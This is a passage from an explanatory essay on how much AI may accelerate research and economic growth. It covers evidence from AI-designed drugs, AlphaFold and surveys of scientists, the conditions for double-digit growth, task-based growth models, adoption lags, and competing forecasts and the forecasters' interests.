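The models' weaknesses were mostly in judgement. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. An April 2026 study of economics papers written by AI similarly attributed 71 per cent of the gap in quality to the ideas. That study predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed.

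Epoch's models also chose their own output over better human work. This could be a serious problem for automated research, because a system that can't identify good work will build on its mistakes. A thousand copies of it might produce many promising results and then choose the wrong one. People can still choose, but they will be slow if they have to read everything.

Epoch is a single organisation, and its staff may favour work that resembles their own. Its tasks are still important evidence because they need little beyond a computer and public information. The models did not have to wait for laboratory experiments or clinical trials, so their own limitations must explain most of the shortfall.

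### Hours saved and untested ideas

In Codreanu and colleagues' survey of 637 American and British scientists, respondents said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half said they use it every day. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that means about 18 per cent more work in the same time. The gain is worthwhile but far smaller than the one Anthropic's staff report, and the estimate relies on the same kind of self-assessment that misled the developers in METR's trial.

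About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. This shift is what we would expect if a weak link limited the pace of research. The scientists whose backlog shrank may work in fields where AI speeds up testing, for example by simulating tests or analysing their results.

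### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold, an AI system that DeepMind released in 2021, removed one slow step in biology research. Before then, working out the shape of a single protein in the laboratory could take months or years. Biologists can now look up a predicted shape in seconds.

AlphaFold seems to have encouraged laboratories to determine more protein structures experimentally. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, reported in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures than comparable scientists. A predicted shape makes raw measurements of a protein easier to interpret, so each experiment becomes more productive. The figure, which DeepMind cites in its publicity for AlphaFold, may be too high if the most capable laboratories were also the quickest to adopt the system.

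In 2024 Andrea Pauli and her colleagues in Vienna used AlphaFold to search for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. It predicted that Tmem81, a protein no one had suspected, joins two known ones on the surface of the sperm. Finding Tmem81 by trial and error would have taken many experiments. The team still had to confirm the prediction in the laboratory, where it showed that male fish and mice without the protein are infertile.

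This is a real acceleration, but only in one part of biology. A 40 per cent rise in new experimental structures is small beside the roughly thousandfold increase in available structures from AlphaFold's predictions. Derek Lowe, a chemist who writes about the drug industry, has argued that not knowing a protein's structure rarely holds up a new medicine. Far more often, a drug fails because it turns out to be unsafe or because the protein it acts on has less to do with the disease than researchers thought.

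### AI-designed drugs in trials

Trial results so far fit Lowe's argument. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), collected results for drugs that companies discovered with AI. In phase I trials, which mainly test safety, 21 of 24 (about 88 per cent) succeeded, compared with roughly 40 to 65 per cent of drugs in general. In phase II, which first tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate.

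With so few drugs, the phase II result could easily be luck. But it makes sense that AI would help more with safety than with effectiveness. Chemists have decades of data on which molecules are toxic or break down too quickly in the body, and AI can learn from it. Nobody has comparable data on the effects of blocking a protein that no drug has blocked before. If the phase I advantage lasts, about two thirds more drugs will reach phase II from the same number entering trials. That would be a substantial improvement from choosing better molecules, even if trials got no faster.

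The best-known example is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. Getting from the choice of protein to a candidate drug took about 18 months, when it often takes several years. Insilico published phase II results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

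The trial had only 71 patients, of whom 18 received the highest dose, so larger trials have to confirm the benefit. By the time of publication, testing in people had taken more than three years, about twice as long as finding the drug. Even if AI had found the drug in a day, patients would have received it only 18 months sooner.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further. In December 2025 Takeda reported that the drug had succeeded in two phase III trials, usually the last stage before a company applies for approval. Its inventors used software to search through possible molecules, but much of that software simulated physics rather than learning from data. The drug is therefore better evidence for the value of computing in drug design than for that of recent AI.

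### Experiments, judgement or time

AI has had its largest effects in mathematics, theoretical physics and perhaps AI research, and its smallest in fields that depend on experiments. This pattern rules out the view that extra intelligence adds little in every field. It also counts against the view that intelligence is the main limit everywhere, and fits the view that other inputs limit the pace of much of science.

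But the same pattern could arise even if experiments were not the main obstacle. Mathematics and programming are also the easiest subjects to train AI in, since a computer can check the answers. AI may be ahead in these subjects because it learned them first. Epoch's tasks support this explanation, because the models fell short on these tasks even though none required experiments. Intelligence, in a broad sense that includes judgement, could still be the main limit on such work, and AI does not yet have enough of it.

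AI has also had little time to produce results. Drugs usually take a decade or more to develop, so the models of 2026 could not yet have changed the number of new medicines, however good they were. We can therefore learn almost nothing about them from the lack of a boom in medicine. AlphaFold's record is more informative because it covers more years.

Research that needs judgement but no laboratory, such as economics, could help to separate these explanations. If AI comes to match the best economists while biologists' backlogs keep growing, experiments are the likelier obstacle in biology. Phase II trials offer a more direct test. If the success rate of AI-designed drugs rose well above 40 per cent across a hundred or so trials, better reasoning would be preventing many failed experiments. That would be evidence that intelligence drives innovation even in one of the fields where the claim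 seemed weakest.

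## From faster research to faster economic growth

If AI let drug companies double the real value of their output within ten years, patients would gain enormously, but economic growth would hardly change. Prescription drugs make up roughly 2 per cent of American GDP, and doubling in ten years means growing by 7.2 per cent a year, so the industry would add only about 0.14 percentage points to annual growth. An advance affects GDP in proportion to how much people spend on the products it improves. To lift growth above 10 per cent, new ideas would have to change most of what people buy, and companies would have to adopt them quickly.

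### Twice as rich in 15 years

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend starting from a level of income and working out the growth rate afterwards. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is forecasting growth of 4.7 per cent a year, more than double the current American rate. Growth at other rates compounds as follows:

| Growth per year | Income after 15 years, as a multiple of today's | After 30 years |
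|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 51 | 2,600 |
| 100% | 33,000 | 1 billion |

Growth would probably speed up gradually, so later years would have to make up for slow early ones. If growth stays at 2 per cent a year for the first five years, becoming ten times as rich within 15 years would require growth of about 25 per cent a year for the remaining ten.

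This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but people can also misjudge what level is plausible. China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year from 1980 to 2010 and became roughly 17 times as large, which few people would have believed in 1980. But China was catching up with technology that already existed, and no country at the frontier has grown that fast for long.

The bottom row of the table comes from a dispute about wording. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 per cent a year. Three doublings over the decade would require growth of only 23 per cent a year. That would still be explosive by most past definitions, but it falls short of the usual 30 per cent threshold.

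### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas think AI's abilities are already exploding, and they accept that standard growth theory allows the economy to explode too. They doubt that it will do so within 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 per cent a year as a more reasonable baseline. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

1. Machines take over work quickly and across the whole economy.
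2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

Economy-wide automation needs robots as well as software, because work that people could do remotely makes up only about a third of American GDP. The world now makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year. If factories made robots at that rate for ten years, there would be about one robot for every four workers in the world. A robot running day and night could work as many hours as four people, so an industry of that size might be enough. But companies would first have to build that industry, and economists surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot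 factories all take years to build.

The condition about spending matters because of Baumol's cost disease. Suppose half of all spending goes on goods that machines produce, and output of those goods grows by 30 per cent a year while everything else grows by 1 per cent. GDP then grows by 15.5 per cent. If those goods become so cheap that they take up only a tenth of spending, GDP grows by 3.9 per cent, even though their output still grows by 30 per cent.

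Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that richer people will spend more on things they value because a particular human provided them, such as care, teaching or craftsmanship. But people buy many services only for the result. Few taxpayers would pay extra for a human to fill in their tax return. Machines might also create new products that people want more of.

Demand could be too weak if wages fell and most income went to a few owners who saved it. Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that consumer spending can grow only if AI creates many jobs. However, the money from selling output always becomes somebody's income. Owners can invest what they don't consume, and governments can tax them and give money to people who have lost their jobs. Weak demand is therefore a better reason to expect a recession during the transition than 15 years of slow growth.

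The five largest American technology companies invested 380 billion dollars in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about twice as high, according to *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

Charles Jones's theory of weak links gives a reason to worry about cyberattacks. If production depends on every essential part, damaging one part can greatly reduce output. Jones gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system. A single attack that cut a year's output by 3 per cent would reduce that year's growth from 12 per cent to about 9 per cent. Attacks would hold growth down for longer only if they kept happening or made firms too afraid to connect AI to important systems. AI can also find and repair the flaws that attackers use.

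The condition about research may be unnecessary. Moll and Imas themselves describe a textbook model in which growth briefly explodes because machines replace workers. Normally, adding machines brings diminishing returns because there are too few people to run them. That limit disappears if machines can also do the work of people. An economy could therefore grow very fast for a while even if technology outside AI improved only at its usual pace.

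### More ideas or more workers?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett developed this point in a March 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They cite official estimates that private research and development (R&D) has added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth since the late 1980s. More and better equipment for each worker contributed several times as much. Erdil and Barnett also argue that an AI able to do everything a researcher does could do most other jobs, so companies would automate much of the economy before fully automating research. The two have since founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the question.

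To illustrate their case, suppose an AI worker costs 50,000 dollars to build, including its robot body, and adds 100,000 dollars a year to output. If owners invest 20 per cent of that output in building more workers, each worker funds 0.4 new ones a year. If a tenth of the workers wear out every year, their number and output both grow by 30 per cent a year, even without new ideas.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) did this calculation more carefully. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, they found that growth would exceed 30 per cent a year if an AI system could do one person's work for less than 15,000 dollars a year and at least a fifth of output was invested. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively ruled out explosive growth.

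One good reply in defence of research, which *The Economist* makes in an article reposted as *Eureka all day long* (2025), is that automating production without improving technology yields growth at a constant rate. In the example, growth stays at 30 per cent for as long as a worker costs 50,000 dollars. It accelerates only if workers become cheaper to build or more productive. Another good reply is that research has to make AI workers cheap enough in the first place. If each cost 200,000 dollars, the same investment would only replace the workers that wore out.

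The other reply is that 0.2 points is probably too low. The official figure covers only the R&D that private American firms report, whereas Charles Jones attributes about one point of annual growth to ideas from all sources. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that a dollar spent on innovation returns at least four dollars to society, even on very conservative assumptions. Davidson and colleagues found that automating research on chips matters far more for explosive growth than automating ordinary production.

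Erdil and Barnett are right that research's small contribution to past growth is a reason not to expect all future growth to come from automated laboratories. But the contribution was small partly because few people do research, and AI could change that. Their argument is strongest for the start of a boom, while research matters more for whether growth then keeps accelerating.

### How GATE reaches 20 per cent growth

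Epoch AI's GATE model combines both routes. In the model, companies spend money on chips, better chip designs and better AI software. This spending increases the amount of AI labour and the share of tasks it can do, which raises output, and companies reinvest part of the gain. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of all economically useful tasks.

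That seems surprisingly high when people still do the other 70 per cent of tasks. It is partly because they no longer have to do the automated 30 per cent and can move to the remaining tasks. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. At that value, the formula for workers who can move between tasks implies that unlimited AI labour on 30 per cent of tasks multiplies total effective labour by about 2.5. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the multiple is about 1.7.

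But a 2.5-fold gain amounts to only five years of growth at 20 per cent. Growth can continue at that pace only if AI keeps taking over new tasks, which happens in GATE because investment is so profitable. The model implies that the world should have invested 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025, about 65 times what the five largest American technology companies spent that year.

Potlogea and Ho say they don't know why the gap is so large. They also think GATE's figure of 23 per cent growth for 2027 is extremely unlikely. They therefore added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to do, and people can't change tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12 per cent when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks.

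The model leaves out the time firms take to adopt new technology and the need for robots to do manual work, both of which would slow growth. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would speed growth up. Its most useful result is that even strong bottlenecks between tasks don't rule out very fast growth. It can't show when such growth would begin, because that depends mostly on investment, which the model gets wrong, and adoption, which it omits.

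### Water pipes and politics

Some critics think that a lack of intelligence isn't what holds growth back. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Fukuyama recalls an engineer from a leading AI company suggesting that AI would soon be able to bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. He replies that engineers already know how to build a good water system, but residents don't want to pay more for water, employees of the water authority fear for their jobs, shopkeepers don't want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs resell water and will use violence to protect the business. A superintelligent machine might understand all this and still be unable to change it.

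The example convincingly explains why poor countries stay poor when so much useful knowledge is freely available. It is less relevant to rich countries, which built their water systems long ago and depend on new ideas for further growth. Cheaper construction would do nothing about the gangs, but it might also weaken some of the opposition, since a city that saved half the cost could afford to compensate the workers and shopkeepers.

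Fukuyama also argues that at 10 per cent growth, China, America and Europe would soon run out of land, water, energy and almost everything else. This is too pessimistic if growth comes from better products instead of more of the same ones. American GDP has risen by more than half since 2000, while the country's energy use has barely changed. But at 10 per cent growth, efficiency would have to improve much faster than it ever has, and AI uses a lot of electricity.

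Nathan Goldschlag and Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, use statistics to argue that something other than ideas is scarce. Their *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* relies on a study by Teresa Fort, Goldschlag and three colleagues, who followed American firms' research, patents and growth for more than four decades. Firms got at least as many patented ideas per dollar of research as before, and ideas helped a firm grow about as much as they used to. Growth was still disappointing because a downward trend affected all firms, with or without new ideas.

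If that is right, Bloom and colleagues misread the data, and research has not become less productive. Instead, something else in the economy would have cancelled out its benefits, and adding millions of AI researchers would do little to fix that.

However, patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, since firms can respond to competition by patenting smaller advances. A firm can also grow by taking customers from its rivals. Suppose two supermarket chains both invent a better delivery service. Each would have lost customers without it, so the idea was valuable to both, but neither grows much. If this became more common, economists would see the same pattern that Fort and colleagues found, with productive research and a steady link between ideas and the growth of individual firms, but no boom. This pattern would be a sign that ideas had become less valuable to the economy as a whole.

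Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest three possible causes of the downward trend. Ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, slower labour force growth may have reduced the number of start-ups, and large firms may use political connections to keep out competitors. They acknowledge that federal regulation alone can't explain the decline. AI could help weaker firms catch up, since they can buy the same systems as the leaders. It has no obvious effect on political connections, and established firms can use it for lobbying too.

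### Electricity, computers and the speed of adoption

Even useful inventions that nobody opposed have taken decades to raise productivity. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*

Installing electric power in factories was easier than reorganizing them to use it well. At first, many owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor, which drove every machine through the same shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building and managers who had learned to think about production differently.

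Computers followed a similar path. The microprocessor appeared in 1971, yet in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth finally rose in the mid-1990s and fell again about ten years later. One forecast in a collection by the economist Cunningham (2025) generalises from such cases that productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted it.

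AI could spread faster than electricity did because most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs, whereas factories had to wait for power lines. AI can also do some of the work of adoption, such as connecting old databases, rewriting software and training staff, while people had to redesign factories for electric motors themselves.

This reply is strong for tasks that one person can hand to AI without asking anyone else, but weaker where firms have to change how people work together. A hospital that wants AI to read its scans has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, negotiate with insurers and perhaps wait for a regulator. AI can prepare the documents in minutes, but the other parties still have to agree. A ten-year gap between invention and boom therefore seems more likely than a gap of two years or forty.

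### AI in the growth figures

AI has so far affected GDP mainly through construction. Stan (2026), in *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*, reports that Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, credits AI spending with supporting world growth, and that Asian hardware makers have gained most. Building a data centre adds to GDP even before anyone uses it. This contribution would disappear if companies stopped expanding, even if AI remained just as useful.

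Haver Analytics calculates that the American economy grew at an annual rate of only 1.75 per cent in the first half of 2026, although business spending on technology grew at double-digit rates. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so American spending on Asian chips adds more to growth in Asia than in America. American productivity growth has also barely risen.

Direct measures of AI show much faster growth. According to Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada found that the "AI economy" in the United States was growing by 2,000 per cent a year. If the price of AI work falls by 95 per cent, the quantity can rise 21-fold while spending rises only 5 per cent.

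Other firms also buy much of this work as an input, and that spending doesn't raise GDP by itself. Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 for AI to draft contracts and charges its clients the same as before. The AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $1,000 and the law firm's falls by the same amount. GDP goes up only if the lawyers use the time they save to serve more clients.

GDP would also leave out some of the most valuable results of faster research. The blog Conversable Economist suggests that AI might give people decades of extra healthy life, which could matter more to them than its effect on economic growth. A cheap pill that prevented dementia might even reduce measured GDP at first, because families would spend less on care.

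### Forecasts and the people who make them

Two forecasts multiply the share of work AI affects by the average gain on that work, and reach very different results. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14 per cent on average. That gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade, or 0.07 per cent a year. As Walsh reports for MIT's business school, Acemoglu called the effect on GDP "nontrivial, but modest". A year earlier, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek considered a scenario in which AI affected all cognitive work, about 60 per cent of the economy, and made it 30 per cent more productive. That would raise productivity by 18 per cent, 27 times Acemoglu's figure.

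The following forecasts cover most of the range:

| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 10 years | 0.07 points a year extra | Firms can profitably use AI for about 5% of tasks |
| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel | 2024 | 10 years | 0.07 to 1.24 points a year extra, median 0.68 | Acemoglu's method, with a wider range of estimates for tasks and savings |
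| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 10 to 15 years | 4 to 5% a year | Abilities explode but spread slowly through the economy |
| Charles Jones | 2026 | 25 to 30 years | Possibly over 5% a year | Machines take over nearly all weak links |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | None given | 10 to 15% a year | AI surpasses leading experts in most fields |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | 2026 | Around 2030 | 15% a year | AI replaces a large share of cognitive work |
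| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 2024 | A decade | 30% a year or more | Superintelligence automates research, then industry |

Anthropic's scenarios describe possibilities, and growth stays in single digits in the "modest" and "substantial" ones. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast of 2.5 per cent growth a year. They expected only about 4 per cent, close to Moll and Imas's baseline, even if AI came to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

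Averages can hide a small chance of extremely fast growth. In simulations by the research organisation RAND, AI that could fully replace workers raised annual growth by 3.8 percentage points on average, compared with AI that only assisted them. The median was lower, at 2.6 points, because a few very high results pulled up the average. RAND considers these figures an upper bound.

Investors seem to expect more than Acemoglu does. Jessica and Jonathan Wachter tried to infer what companies must believe for their AI spending to make sense. In one of the milder scenarios, as summarised in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, AI grows from about 3 per cent of the economy to 8 per cent and adds about 5 per cent to GDP by 2030. Companies may be wrong, as many telephone companies were when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s.

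Many of the forecasters have a stake in AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, runs a fund that bets on AI. Korinek joined Anthropic after writing the forecast above. Charles Jones discloses in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay on AI and the economy, that he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026. The company approached him only after the essay had reached the proof stage, so the job is unlikely to have influenced it, and his forecast is far below Amodei's. Incentives can't explain the whole disagreement, though. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that technologists and economists stay far apart even when they have an incentive to agree, and suggests that they start from different assumptions about how the world changes.

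Past forecasts offer some evidence about whose assumptions are better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

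This is a good reason to distrust growth forecasts that assume slow progress in AI. It is much weaker evidence against Moll and Imas, who already assume that AI's abilities will explode. Someone who correctly predicted the Olympiad result could still be wrong about how quickly firms will change the way they work.

Some people who take explosive growth seriously have bet on it. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill and two others win if American GDP per person rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. A rebound from a recession doesn't count. They staked 60,000 dollars against 240,000 from Moll and the investor Andrew Ho, so the bet makes sense for MacAskill's side if they think their chance of winning is above 20 per cent. Imas is not part of the bet. Moll could win and still be wrong about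 growth. If the economy grew by 12 per cent in 2033, he would collect the money, but his baseline of 4 to 5 per cent would look far too low.
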